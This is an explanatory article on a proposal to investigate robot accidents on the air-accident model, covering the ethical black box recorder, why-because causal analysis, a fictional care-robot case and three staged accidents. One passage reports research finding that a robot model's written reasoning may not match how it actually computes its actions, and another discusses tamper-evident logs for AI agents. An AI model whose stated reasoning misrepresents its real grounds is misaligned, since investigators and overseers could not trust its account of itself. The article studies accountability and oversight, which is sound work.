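# Alan Winfield's proposal to investigate robot accidents on the air-accident model

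## The air-accident model and the investigation procedure proposed for robots

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and Marina Jirotka, of the computer science department at the University of Oxford, have proposed investigating robot accidents in much the same way as air crashes. An independent investigator would lead a team that reads the robot's recorded data, interviews the people who were there, works out the causes and recommends changes.

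The proposal began in 2017, when Winfield and Jirotka argued that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", a counterpart of the flight data recorder, the crash-resistant unit that stores an aircraft's data for investigators. In 2019 they started RoboTIPS, a five-year project to develop both the recorder and a way of using it. Jirotka leads the project, and the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funds it. In *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield (2019) described it as probably the first systematic study of how to investigate accidents with social robots. The team uses "social robot" for any robot that works among people, including care robots, toys and self-driving cars.

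Carl Macrae of Nottingham University Business School, who had written a book on how airlines manage risk, contributed the knowledge of accident investigation. *Robot Accident Investigation*, the 2021 chapter Macrae wrote with Winfield, Winkle and three others, sets out the procedure.

### What the team takes from aviation

Britain founded the first national agency for investigating air accidents in 1915, and states agreed international rules in the middle of the century. Ladkin (2012), in *Root Cause Analysis*, summarises what those rules demand. Member states of the International Civil Aviation Organisation must investigate major accidents, look for factors that might cause further ones, and recommend remedies. They must also report any hazard they come across on the way, even one that had nothing to do with the crash. (Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety at Bielefeld University,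 also developed the method of causal analysis that the robot team adopted.)

Winfield and colleagues, drawing on Macrae's earlier work, say that investigators of every air accident ask what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent a recurrence. They answer the first two questions in order to answer the third, so an explanation that leads to no practical recommendation is incomplete.

This purpose is also why investigators keep blame out. In aviation, they may use what they collect in a major inquiry only to improve safety, and nobody may use it to punish individuals or pursue a legal claim against a company. Airlines apply the same rule internally. Their safety departments are separate from operations and do not pass information to line managers for discipline. People who expect no punishment are more willing to say what they did. Responsibility still matters, but somebody else has to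 settle it in a separate inquiry. Ladkin points out that lawyers, moral philosophers and victims' relatives care about it at least as much as about causes.

Air-accident investigators use flight recorders that capture thousands of parameters, but they also interview pilots and maintenance engineers and read company policies. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues argue in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that a robot's recorder likewise improves safety only as part of an investigation by people, who must not take the robot's account of itself as neutral. They add that not every detail of aviation practice will carry over to robots immediately.

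Most investigations are far smaller than the famous ones. Airlines and hospitals each conduct hundreds or thousands a year, often within days or weeks. Many concern near misses, in which a safety-relevant failure occurred but nobody was harmed. One of Macrae's examples is a badly specified maintenance procedure that leads to an abandoned take-off. Airlines share data so that others can learn from these investigations, and Winfield and colleagues would like robot manufacturers to do the same, under the motto "anybody's accident is everybody's accident".

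This approach is based on the Swiss cheese model of accidents, which the psychologist James Reason made popular. A system has several layers of defence, such as alarms, training, backup equipment and regulation, and each layer has holes. An accident happens when the holes line up, so investigators examine all the layers and ask why each hole was there, instead of stopping at the last person who made a mistake.

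### Why the team expects more accidents from social robots

An industrial robot typically works in a cage, in a space that engineers have arranged for it, with trained operators. A social robot has none of these protections. It works within reach of people, and Winfield and colleagues consider this proximity the greatest risk. Its users may be children, or elderly or disabled people, who get about as much preparation as they would for using a vacuum cleaner. Homes are untidy and keep changing, and people behave unpredictably in them.

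The range of possible harm is wider too. Besides injuring someone, a social robot can deceive a user into believing that it cares for them, encourage them to rely on it too much, or violate their privacy or dignity. The proposal includes these psychological harms among the matters to investigate, which stretches the word "accident" well past its meaning in aviation. Unlike a bruise, which happens at a particular time and place, over-reliance may build up over months, making it much less clear what event an investigator would be explaining.

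From these differences, Winfield and his co-authors forecast more accidents per robot than in industry. They had no accident rates to test this forecast because hardly anybody was counting robot accidents. More than 2.4 million industrial robots were in use worldwide, but a search of the US workplace-safety regulator's records since 1984 found 43 robot accidents, 29 of them fatal. Another US agency had found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, and a Finnish study had analysed 25 severe accidents over 17 years. Surgical robots were better documented, with 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries reported over more than 1.75 million procedures. There was almost no data on robots in shops and homes. Winfield and his co-authors knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because a newspaper reported it.

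The Finnish figures give the forecast some indirect support. Only about a fifth of those accidents happened while the machines were running undisturbed, and many happened while someone was dealing with a fault. Typically, the robot made a movement that a worker standing inside its working area did not expect. If industrial robots injure people mainly when people come close and something is out of the ordinary, it is reasonable to infer that a robot that always operates close to people in disorderly rooms would have a worse safety record, though a count of actual accidents would be stronger evidence.

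### From evidence to causes

Winfield and colleagues divide an investigation into four stages: gathering information, analysing the facts, drawing conclusions and, where necessary, implementing remedies. To analyse the facts, they use why-because analysis, which Ladkin and colleagues developed mainly for transport accidents.

The investigators first collect testimony, the recorder's data, forensic evidence and information about the setting. Paul-Stüve (2005), in *A Practical Guide to the Why-Because Analysis Method*, advises them to check the quality of each source, split the story into single events and separate presumptions from facts. They then link the facts in a why-because list, which pairs each causal factor with its effect. Once they are clear about the sequence of events and who took part, they agree on what the accident was, and this becomes the top node of a diagram called the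 why-because graph. They place its immediate causes underneath, then the causes of those, and continue until they reach the level of detail they want. Finally, they check the graph for errors and gaps.

Some of the causes are things that did not happen, which the team calls "unevents". Because infinitely many things fail to happen, investigators need a way to choose which ones to include. In *Analysing Aviation Accidents Using WB-Analysis*, Ladkin and Loer use operating procedures to decide. If following the procedures would have led to an event that did not occur, its absence belongs in the history. For example, if a care robot is supposed to call for help after a fall and does not, the missing call is an unevent.

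A link belongs in the graph if it passes the counterfactual test, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. Ladkin's worked example, *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, states the test as a question about A and B, which both occurred: would B still have occurred if A had not, but everything else had stayed the same? A is a necessary causal factor of B if the answer is "no", but not if it is "yes" or "it could have". A separate completeness test checks whether the listed factors were together enough to cause B.

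The chapter recommends a team of five to do this work:

- an independent lead investigator with experience of accidents
- an independent expert on human-robot interaction
- an independent expert on robot hardware and software
- a senior manager from the place where the accident happened
- a senior engineer from the robot's manufacturer

Some cases might also call for a psychologist or a senior health-care specialist. Winfield and his co-authors do not specify which public body would appoint the team. They include the manufacturer because investigators will need its data logs and its knowledge of the machine, as they did after fatal crashes of partly automated cars. But two of the five members come from organisations that the findings may embarrass. The no-blame rule makes this easier to accept, since neither organisation would be helping to build a legal case against itself. The independent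 members would still have to watch for a graph that leaves out the manufacturer's design decisions.

### The case of Rose

The chapter works through a fictional accident to illustrate the procedure. Rose, an elderly woman, lives in a retirement complex with an assistance robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and is supposed to call for help if she falls. Sensors around the flat track her movements and pass data to the robot through a central home hub. One day her neighbour Barbara finds her on the floor. The robot has raised no alarm, and a paramedic sees it moving about "aimlessly".

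The investigators photograph the flat and interview everyone they can. Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a high cupboard and slipping, but nothing after that. She had not put on her fall-alert bracelet. The paramedics judge from her condition that she was too weak to make the robot hear her from more than two metres away. Barbara was too shocked to notice where the robot was. The manager of the complex explains how residents set up their smart homes. Rose's doctor reports limited mobility and growing forgetfulness but no acute illness. Michelle, the cleaner, describes her weekly routine, which ends with wiping the robot all over with disinfectant, as the complex requires for infection control.

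Then the team reads the ethical black box, which holds the previous 24 hours of the robot's data. The robot had been losing its connection to the home hub on and off throughout, including when Rose fell. Its camera and navigation sensors seem to have been producing errors, and it had no record of a fall. It had asked Rose aloud several times for help with the lost connection, but she most likely did not understand the problem.

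The investigators conclude that there were two accidents, and they give the graph a top node for each. The first is Rose's fall, whose causes involve the chair and the high cupboard but not the robot. The second is the robot's failure to raise the alarm. The robot had four ways of learning that Rose was in trouble, and all of them failed. The last column of the table shows the counterfactual test for each.

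| Route to an alarm | Why it failed | Had this alone worked, would the alarm have gone out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot hears Rose call | It was too far away, most likely because without the hub it did not know where she was | No. It could not have sent a call |
| The robot's own sensors detect the fall | Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them | No. It could not have sent a call |
| The bracelet signals a fall | Rose was not wearing it | No. The bracelet reaches the robot through the hub |
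| The flat's sensors detect the fall | Their data reach the robot through the hub | Probably, since this means restoring the link |

The lost link cut the robot off from information about Rose, and would have stopped it from passing on an alarm even if it had heard her or sensed the fall. Winfield and colleagues describe this over-reliance on the hub as aligned holes in several layers of defence.

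They end the case with six recommendations, in order of priority:

1. Give the robot a backup means of communication, for instance over the mobile phone network.
2. When the Wi-Fi fails, have the robot alert a maintenance engineer over the backup instead of telling Rose.
3. Let the home hub place an emergency call itself when the bracelet is triggered.
4. Make the robot's microphones more sensitive.
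5. Have the robot remind Rose every day to put on her bracelet.
6. Advise the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot.

The ranking is sensible, but it is not derived from the graph. Why-because analysis gives little guidance on countermeasures, a limitation Ladkin attributes to its not sorting facts into technical, organisational and other kinds. The remedies also work in combination, which tends to be hard to see in a ranked list. The first recommendation, a backup link, would have let the robot call out, but would not by itself have brought anyone to Rose's door, because the robot did not know that she had fallen. Together with the second recommendation it does far more, since an engineer might have repaired a connection that had been dropping for a day. The direct call from the hub depends on Rose wearing the bracelet, and better microphones depend on the backup link.

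### What the counterfactual test can show here

The same difficulty affects the causes. If Rose had been wearing the forgotten bracelet, the alarm would still have failed because the link was down, so by the simple test the bracelet was not a causal factor in the missing alarm. The test rules out the damaged sensors and the robot's distance from Rose for the same reason. That leaves the lost link, but the robot's fall detection relied partly on its own damaged sensors, so it might still have missed the fall with the link restored. A factor fails the test if the accident could have happened without it. Applied strictly, the test might therefore leave the second accident with no necessary cause.

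Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when each of several causes would have been enough to produce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis thought that symmetrical cases, in which neither cause pre-empts the other, make poor tests of a theory because they yield no clear judgement. An accident investigator can't set a case aside because its causes are hard to judge.

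Ladkin's method deals with the problem by making an exception. His worked example concerns an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, hit an earth bank and burned. The test fails to show that the fire damaged the aircraft, because the impact would have damaged it even without a fire. Ladkin tells analysts to notice that such a case is overdetermined, expect the test not to work, and establish the causal link in some other way. In the Warsaw case the link holds by definition, because a burning aircraft is suffering damage. He also tries adding a separate node for "fire-caused damage" and finds that the same problem arises one step up. Ladkin and Loer had similarly said in 1998 that they identify such cases and handle them individually.

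In Rose's case, "some other way" has to mean knowing how the robot and the flat were connected, because the meaning of "damaged sensor" does not imply "no alarm". An engineer who traces the connections can see that the bracelet route was blocked at two points, once by Rose's forgetting and once by the hub. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe a more systematic repair, used in later theories of causation, which is to test for dependence while supposing that the other cause was absent. If the link had held and every other route had still failed, the bracelet would have made the difference between an alarm and silence, so it counts as a cause after all. However, somebody has to choose what to suppose, and the simple test was attractive partly because it left less to the investigator's judgement.

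The simple test can still work when a robot has several safeguards. If the four routes had been independent, repairing any one of them would have produced an alarm, so each of the four failures would have passed the test as a necessary cause. The test goes wrong in Rose's flat because the routes all share the hub. If an investigator imagines repairing one safeguard after another and finds that nothing changes, that is a good reason to look for something they have in common. Such a search would lead to the paper's highest-priority recommendation, a backup for the link.

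The bracelet and the disinfectant deserve attention whether or not they count as causes. Next time the link may hold and the sensors may fail. Aviation's duty to report hazards unconnected with the accident covers this situation. If someone investigating a robot accident adopted that duty along with the graph, they could tell the cleaner to stop using the wipes without first settling whether the accident was overdetermined.

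Winfield and colleagues invented the fall, the witnesses and the recorder's data, so they could adjust the evidence as they liked. In Winfield's 2019 version, doctors find bruises on the woman's legs consistent with the robot having run into her, but the 2021 chapter has no bruises, and its investigators clear the robot of causing the fall. The invented evidence also makes the investigation easier. The recorder works, the witnesses are candid, and the damage to the sensors is "almost certainly" due to disinfectant, although nobody in the story examines the sensors. The case illustrates the procedure clearly enough for a reader to find its weak points, but it cannot validate the procedure, because the same people invented both the evidence and the findings. Winfield and colleagues planned to try the procedure next on mock accidents, with real robots and volunteer investigators.

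## The ethical black box: what it records and how

Staging accidents with real robots required a working recorder. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka had proposed that the ethical black box continuously store data from the robot's sensors and its relevant internal states. They argued that the public was unlikely to trust robots without such a device, and that it would be critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident and essential for establishing accountability. The aim of accountability is in tension with a no-blame investigation, because lawyers can assign fault using the same log that investigators use to prevent further accidents.

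The recorder is called "ethical" because, as Winfield and colleagues explain in a footnote to the 2021 chapter, "it would be unethical not to have one". It makes no moral judgements itself, although it could store those of a robot that does. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggests recording the states of a robot's "ethical governor", the component that handles its ethical reasoning, so that investigators can see why the robot reached a wrong decision.

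Aircraft and cars already carry data recorders, but those in aircraft cover a much longer period. Winfield and colleagues say that a flight data recorder keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's event data recorder as little as 30 seconds. Recorders in US cars have kept even less, with two readings a second for the 5 seconds before a crash. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, is raising this to ten readings a second for 20 seconds (*Event Data Recorders*, 2024). Manufacturers will phase in the change over four years from September 2028, according to the Federal Register (2026).

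A few seconds of data can be enough for a car because a crash is sudden and obvious. A social robot may not detect its accident, as in Rose's case, so its recorder has to run continuously and keep hours or days of data.

### One-way data flow

A robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and sends commands to its motors. The recorder takes time-stamped data from all three stages. It should store both the command sent to each motor and what the motor did, because comparing them helps an investigator tell a bad decision from a mechanical fault.

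Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder. If the recorder could influence the robot, it might contribute to an accident, and investigators would have to treat it as a suspect. (A software recorder that shares the controller's processor can't be perfectly passive, since it could still slow the controller down.)

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) admit in a footnote to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* that one of their suggested uses would break this rule. They would like a robot to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", but its controller would then have to read its own log. A separate program could do the explaining instead. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes a chat system in which language models answer questions about a robot's behaviour from the logs of ROS, a widely used set of robot software. If such a program works from a copy of the log and replies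 on its own screen, it doesn't need to send anything back to the robot's controller.

Winfield started coding a recorder in early 2021 for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled laboratory robot. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) describes the plan for a general Python module with two parts that programmers adapt to each robot: a list of the data to store and a function that fetches them. The e-puck's list covered two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a decision code, such as 1 for "stop" or 2 for "turn left". By May 2022, when Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) appeared, the team had also tested a recorder for another robot, MiRo, and then written down what any such recorder should store.

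### Draft standard 0.1

The 2022 draft covers only the data and their format. A recorder that follows it holds three types of record:

- One *meta data* record identifies the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder and a responsible person with contact details.
- One *data data* record gives the number of stored records, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and the place where the next one will go.
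- Many *robot data* records hold what the robot sensed, decided and did.

When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest robot data records first. The draft has no command to stop overwriting after an accident. Rose's fictional recorder held 24 hours of data, so if her neighbour had found her two days later and the robot had kept moving about the flat, the recorder would have overwritten the data from her fall.

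A robot data record has fields for motor commands and positions, battery level, touch and infrared sensors, acceleration, temperature, sound clips, camera images, the user's commands, and the robot's replies, decisions and Wi-Fi connection. A free-form field holds any other data. Each field starts with a four-character label.

Winfield and colleagues give an example from a simple wheeled robot that is avoiding an obstacle:

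| Entry | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| RD | This is a robot data record |
| recS 017:00000nnn | It has 17 fields; "nnn" is a placeholder in the character count |
| ebbD 2022:04:20 | The recorder wrote it on 20 April 2022 |
| ebbT 16:40:20:000 | The time was 16:40 and 20 seconds |
| batL 255 | Battery level, on a scale the draft does not define |
| actV 001:-175.54 | Angle of the left wheel |
| actV 002:102.09 | Angle of the right wheel |
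| irSe 001 to 005, and 008, each 0.05 | Six infrared sensors give the same low reading |
| irSe 006:0.23 and 007:0.15 | Two sensors give higher readings, presumably because they face the obstacle |
| decC 0020:obstacle detected | Decision number 20, with the reason for it |
| wifi 1:255 | The robot is connected, with a good signal |
| chkS CFA3569A | Checksum, for detecting errors in the record |

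A comment printed beside the decision describes it as "turning left to avoid obstacle on right". An investigator with only the record could not be sure of that, because manufacturers choose their own decision codes and the meta data record has no place for a list of their meanings or a plan of the sensors' positions. The example also contains the wheels' positions but not the commands sent to them, so an investigator could not tell from it whether the wheels had moved as commanded.

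It also breaks the draft's own rules by omitting the compulsory time on the robot's own clock and giving a Wi-Fi strength of 255, above the permitted maximum of 99. Such errors are forgivable in a version 0.1, but a standard is supposed to ensure that the same investigator can read logs produced by different programmers. The team published the draft as a request for comments and promised further versions. The project's list of *Publications and useful links*, with entries up to 2025, includes no later draft.

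The optional fields are a more serious weakness. Apart from the standard header, a robot data record must contain only the robot's clock time and a checksum. Everything about sensors, motors and decisions is optional, so a manufacturer could comply with a log that contained almost nothing else. Some flexibility makes sense, since a robot without a camera has no images to store, but the draft could have required data from every sensor and motor the robot has.

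In the 2021 chapter, Winfield and colleagues expected the recorder to store more. For Pepper, a social robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, the data would include images, sound, joint positions, speech and the robot's location. The draft has no dedicated field for location, even though the investigators in Rose's case needed to know how far away the robot had been.

### One day of data

The draft suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every 2 seconds and camera images at most once every 10 seconds. It suggests logging irregular events, such as a spoken command, when they occur.

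At these rates, the black box makes 43,200 sensor records a day. The example record would take up a little over 200 characters, so a day's records come to less than 10 megabytes. The draft's example gives each image a length of 307,200 bytes, so a day's 8,640 images come to about 2.65 gigabytes. Storing them as hexadecimal text, as the draft does, takes two characters per byte and raises the total to about 5.3 gigabytes. This is probably too high, because the field is meant for compressed images and 307,200 bytes looks like the size of an uncompressed one. It is exactly the size of a 640 by 480 pixel image at one byte per pixel.

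Even at the higher total, a 64-gigabyte memory card would hold about 12 days of records, and a whole year without images would fit into less than 4 gigabytes. Records that long could matter for investigating harms that develop slowly, such as over-reliance. The draft doesn't include a method for fitting an image of 600,000 characters into the space left by a sensor record of 200.

Recording every two seconds could miss a collision. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels a metre in that time, so it could bump into a child and back away between two records. The new US rule for cars requires readings twenty times as often. With sensor records this small, a robot's recorder could match that rate and still produce less than 200 megabytes a day.

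### Tampering, damage and privacy

Winfield and colleagues define the ethical black box as a system for "securely" recording data, but the draft does little to make it secure. The checksum is a short code, computed from a record by a hash function, that changes if the record changes. The draft describes it inconsistently as four characters, as eight hexadecimal characters, and as the result of a 64-bit hash function, which would need sixteen. The draft also specifies a non-cryptographic hash function, which is good at catching accidental damage but offers no protection against deliberate edits, because anyone who edits a record can compute a new checksum.

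Developers of recorders for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers) have taken this problem more seriously. "A log anyone can edit is not evidence," according to *NovaFabric* (2026), because a doctored log looks the same as a genuine one without cryptographic protection. A common remedy is to include in each record a cryptographic hash of the previous one, so that changing an old record breaks every later link. Whoever controls the whole log could still rebuild the chain, so someone outside should hold a copy of the latest hash.

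*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) tested this last step on an invented dispute between two organisations. Every version of its recorder held enough information to settle the dispute, but a neutral party could verify the answer only with the version that posted a commitment to a public blockchain. With the others, the neutral party had to trust one side's key or server. A robot investigation has a similar problem when the manufacturer both supplies the log and has a seat on the team. A robot would not need a blockchain, because it could send a hash of its log to an independent body once an hour.

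The log also has to survive the accident. The 2021 chapter called for a rugged unit like an aircraft's, but the draft does not cover hardware. It allows the recorder to be software on the robot's own computer, where a fault that destroys the computer could also destroy the log. It also allows the recorder to run elsewhere and receive data over a network. If that network is the home Wi-Fi, the recorder would stop receiving data whenever the connection failed, and a failed connection was the main fault in the Rose case.

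Collecting better evidence usually means intruding more on people's privacy. A recorder with every field in use would store pictures of the inside of someone's home, clips of conversation and whatever people said to the robot. In 2017, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* had already listed privacy among the questions that needed research, along with what to record, how often and for how long. The draft has no rules on encryption or on who may read the log, and it provides for deletion only by overwriting.

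In aviation, these rules matter even to people who accept recording as part of their job. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) requires new US aircraft to keep 25 hours of cockpit sound instead of 2. Pilots' unions objected, according to Air Data News' *FAA mandates 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on new aircraft*. The regulator replied that existing protections restrict the recordings to safety investigations, but acknowledged continuing concern about what happens once airlines get them back. A visitor to Rose's flat would have no union and might not know that the robot was recording. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes putting only redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller ones if the case deserves a closer look, a compromise that would also suit robots.

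### Recording the decisions of a learned model

The decision field holds a four-digit code and, optionally, a reason. This is adequate for an e-puck that follows rules written by a programmer. If the rule is "when there is an obstacle on the right, turn left", the obstacle is the reason for the turn, and the software can log it. Many newer robots instead use a neural network that has learned from examples to turn camera images into movements, so no programmer wrote a rule that the recorder could copy into the field.

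One approach is to keep the final choice of action outside the network. In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, Temel (2026) describes a system called TRACE, in which learned models can recognise objects but a separate layer compares possible actions and logs the comparison. In one simulated case, a warehouse robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away. The log records the distance and an estimated collision risk of 0.70. It also records that the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. This very nearly answers the counterfactual question that investigators ask in why-because analysis.

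Temel reports that the log contained an action, alternatives and a reason for 98.1% of 500 simulated decisions, although the paper's count of 23 incomplete records would make it 95.4%. Both figures measure only whether the entries exist, not whether they are correct. Temel estimates that the extra detail takes 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day per robot at ten decisions a second, which is comparable to the draft's images.

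Other robots use a single model that writes out its reasoning in words before it acts. This text may not give the robot's actual reason for acting, even though it would be easy to copy into the reason field. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a driving model, from before and after further training by trial and error, on 200 scenes. The later version often planned a better path even when its written reasoning was no better or was worse. They also point out that written reasoning can match the scene and the action perfectly even if the model computes the action in some other way.

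*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) found a closer connection in a different model, which controlled a simulated robot. The experimenters garbled the robot's instructions, which made it fail more often, and then replaced the model's reasoning with the reasoning it had produced from the clean instructions. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, so the text was clearly steering the robot. Corrupting the reasoning had the greatest effect in tasks where only the words determined the goal.

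The two results concern different models and tasks, and together they suggest that investigators shouldn't assume either answer. They would have to test the model involved in the accident by rerunning it on the same inputs with its reasoning altered, or on inputs changed to put the child a metre further away. For that they need an exact copy of the model and everything it received. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also considers complete inputs necessary for reconstructing an incident. Draft 0.1 has no dedicated field for the model's version, and if a robot processes ten camera images a second, the draft's default rate would record only one in every 100.

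## The staged accidents and what they showed

Between 2022 and 2024 the RoboTIPS team tried out the recorder and the investigation procedure on three invented accidents. They involved a care robot, a toy robot dog and an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears to help with lifting.

### How to stage a robot accident

Car makers crash cars with dummies inside, and other researchers have staged industrial robot accidents with a manikin. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) uses human volunteers instead, because an investigator can't interview a manikin. The researchers believe nobody studying human-robot interaction had staged both an accident and its investigation this way before.

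One volunteer plays the victim. Others play direct witnesses, who see the accident or find the victim, and indirect witnesses, such as a manager or someone from the manufacturer. The team tells the victim the whole story in advance to avoid frightening them, but tells the others only about their own roles. The others wait in a side room until the stage manager calls them, and first see the accident or its aftermath when they walk in. The stage manager prompts the few actions the story needs, and the volunteers improvise the rest, including their lines.

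If the story includes an injury, the stage manager stops the action at that moment and helps the victim into the position the others will find them in. The team assesses the risks beforehand, changes the scenario if necessary and gets approval from a university ethics committee.

The investigators, who are also volunteers, arrive later the same day. They know what type of robot was involved but nothing about the story. Ideally their leader has experience of accident investigation. Winfield and colleagues do not consider expertise in robotics essential.

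Winfield and colleagues argue that although the accident is a simulation, "its investigation is not a simulation", because the investigators don't know what happened, and they use the same kinds of evidence and ask the same three questions as they would in a real case. They concede that a real investigation would take weeks or months and need more people. In a rougher manuscript of the paper, kept in Oxford's repository, they also mention that the findings have no direct real-world consequences.

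That last difference probably matters most. A volunteer playing a careless supervisor won't lose a job or face a lawsuit, so they have little reason to hide anything. A staged accident therefore can't test whether the no-blame rule would make people candid about a robot.

### Witnesses on Zoom

The pandemic closed the laboratory just as the team was ready to stage its first accident, so the team began by interviewing witnesses online. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) describes 22 interviews from November 2020 in which members of the public played the neighbour who finds Rose on her floor. The team excluded anyone with a degree in robotics or medicine.

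An interviewer told the story using a series of drawings. Participants imagined that they were 70 years old, practised giving commands to their own assistance robot, and then knocked on Rose's door and got no answer. From then on they chose what to do, and the interviewer used a decision tree to tell them what happened next. Whatever they asked Rose's robot, it replied only that it could not connect to the internet and needed help. Finally, the interviewer moved the story to the next day and, playing the manager of the complex, asked participants what they had done and seen.

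Everyone who entered the flat tried to get medical help, and 19 of the 22 mentioned the robot without prompting. But several left out that the robot had spoken to them or moved closer, even though only minutes had passed and even when the interviewer asked about it directly. Webb and colleagues give no exact count and could not tell whether people had forgotten these details or thought them too trivial to mention. A recorder that logs speech and movement could provide the missing details.

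Seven participants tried to get the robot working again, for example by looking for a reset button. In a real accident, a helpful neighbour might restart the robot and alter the evidence before any investigator arrived.

The interviews are weaker evidence of how people would behave. Only two participants said they would check whether Rose's door was unlocked, while several said they would first go home to fetch their robot. The participants knew the study was about robots and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Sixteen of them were 35 or younger, and a couple first responded to Rose's fall with a joke. The drawings also could not show the robot moving back and forth beside Rose, which probably explains why only two people suggested it had run into her.

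### The care robot

The first live accident used the same story, with a humanoid Pepper robot in a mock flat at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (*What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, 2020) had planned to hire an actor to play an 85-year-old woman, with a neighbour who knew nothing about robotics and a paramedic from the health-care professions, and to keep the project's researchers off the investigation team.

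The pilot on 7 April 2022 was more modest. Five men from the robotics laboratory played all the roles, so Rose became Ross. The investigators were Lars Kunze and Keri Grieman, both from Oxford. Winfield reported that neither knew the circumstances of the accident, although one version of the story and its solution had been in print since 2021 and the team had turned it into a radio play. Both had links to the project, whose publication list includes work by each of them.

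The investigators inspected the robot and the scene, read the log and interviewed Ross and the four witnesses, whose testimony was "not always reliable". According to Winfield, they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident and recommended several operational changes. Winfield withheld the details because the team wanted to run the same accident again with other people.

It did so in July, with five amateur actors and two new investigators, one an expert in accident investigation and the other in robot safety. RoboTIPS (2025), the project's own news page, reports that they too reached the right answer and gave useful feedback on the recorder. The team promised a full report in an open-access journal, but the project's publication list, which runs to 2025, contains no paper devoted to this investigation. Outsiders therefore don't know what either pair concluded or how much they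 relied on the log.

### The robot dog

The second case concerned psychological harm to a young girl with a robot dog. In the story, the girl's attachment to the dog becomes addictive and stressful. The causes include a software virus that changes how the dog behaves.

The team staged only the investigation, in Oxford on 21 June 2023, after a dress rehearsal in April. For ethical and practical reasons, it did not act out the accident or its effect on the girl. The investigators questioned witnesses and inspected data from the ethical black box, and RoboTIPS reports that they found the cause of the dog's misbehaviour.

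The virus gave the investigators a definite technical fault to look for. If a child became just as dependent on a toy that was working as designed, the log would show no fault, and investigators would have to compare months of use with changes in the child's life. Even with the virus, explaining why the dog misbehaved only partly explains why the girl suffered, and the project's short account doesn't describe how the investigators connected the two.

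Pericle Salvini, who helped prepare the accident scenarios, later wrote a paper with Winfield and Jirotka. Its title suggests that it goes further, to investigating psychological accidents with data recorders. They took it to a conference in Paris in February 2025, where it was a poster, according to RoboTIPS. In *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI*, Winfield (2025) mentions presenting the team's accident work there but gives no findings. No full text appears to be public. *Pericle Salvini*, an online bibliography with entries up to 2026, lists neither this paper nor the promised report on the care robot.

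### The exoskeleton

In 2021 Winfield and colleagues planned to use autonomous vehicles for the third accident, but they instead chose an upper-body exoskeleton from Tribonix, a Bristol company. The exoskeleton investigation is the only one of the three they have published in detail.

The exoskeleton fastens to the wearer's upper arms and forearms, weighs 6.2 kilograms and helps to lift loads of up to 6 kilograms. Sensors detect the electrical activity of the wearer's muscles, and the controller uses their readings to decide when to drive the motors at the elbows. The team built a recorder that stored 12 values once a second:

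- four muscle readings, from the biceps and triceps of each arm
- two decision signals, one for each elbow motor
- the position, torque and temperature of each elbow

The exoskeleton sent these values over Bluetooth to a laptop, which stored them in a file.

In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton to put boxes on high shelves in a warehouse while Mike supervises. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the machine's extra strength to push him, which Paul denies. Mike goes home. Paul's manager and colleagues urge him to take a break, but he goes back to work without waiting for a new supervisor. Soon afterwards the new supervisor finds him unconscious on the floor.

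Paul later says that a box fell on him when the exoskeleton stopped responding, and that the exoskeleton kept him from raising his hands to protect his face. The paramedic could not move Paul's arm because the exoskeleton was stiff. The manager's theory is that Paul was upset after the scuffle and made a wrong movement.

Volunteers acted this out on 21 February 2024. The organisers deliberately disconnected the exoskeleton's power, choosing a moment when the volunteer was not moving a box. An unplanned fault also meant that the recorder captured no data from the muscle sensors.

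Carl Macrae led the investigation with one colleague, Jack Hughes. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed six people and then read the log. Like the investigators in the Rose story, they soon decided they had two accidents to explain.

The log recorded no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. Without the muscle readings, the investigators could not be confident of this. Winfield and colleagues describe the investigators' confidence as low, but the Oxford manuscript calls it "reasonable", so the label looks like a loose judgement by the authors rather than a rating on a scale.

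Even the missing readings might not have shown whether Paul pushed Mike. The recorder tracked only the elbows, and a person can shove someone with a shoulder while keeping both elbows still. A shove can also begin and end between two readings a second apart. No one can check whether the investigators' answer was right, because the published story never establishes whether the push happened.

Of the published tests, Paul's fall is the best example of the recorder's value. Witnesses had suggested either that the exoskeleton froze or that Paul made a mistake. The log gave the investigators good reason to prefer the first explanation, because every value dropped to zero at the time of the fall. They concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost all power while Paul was lifting a box.

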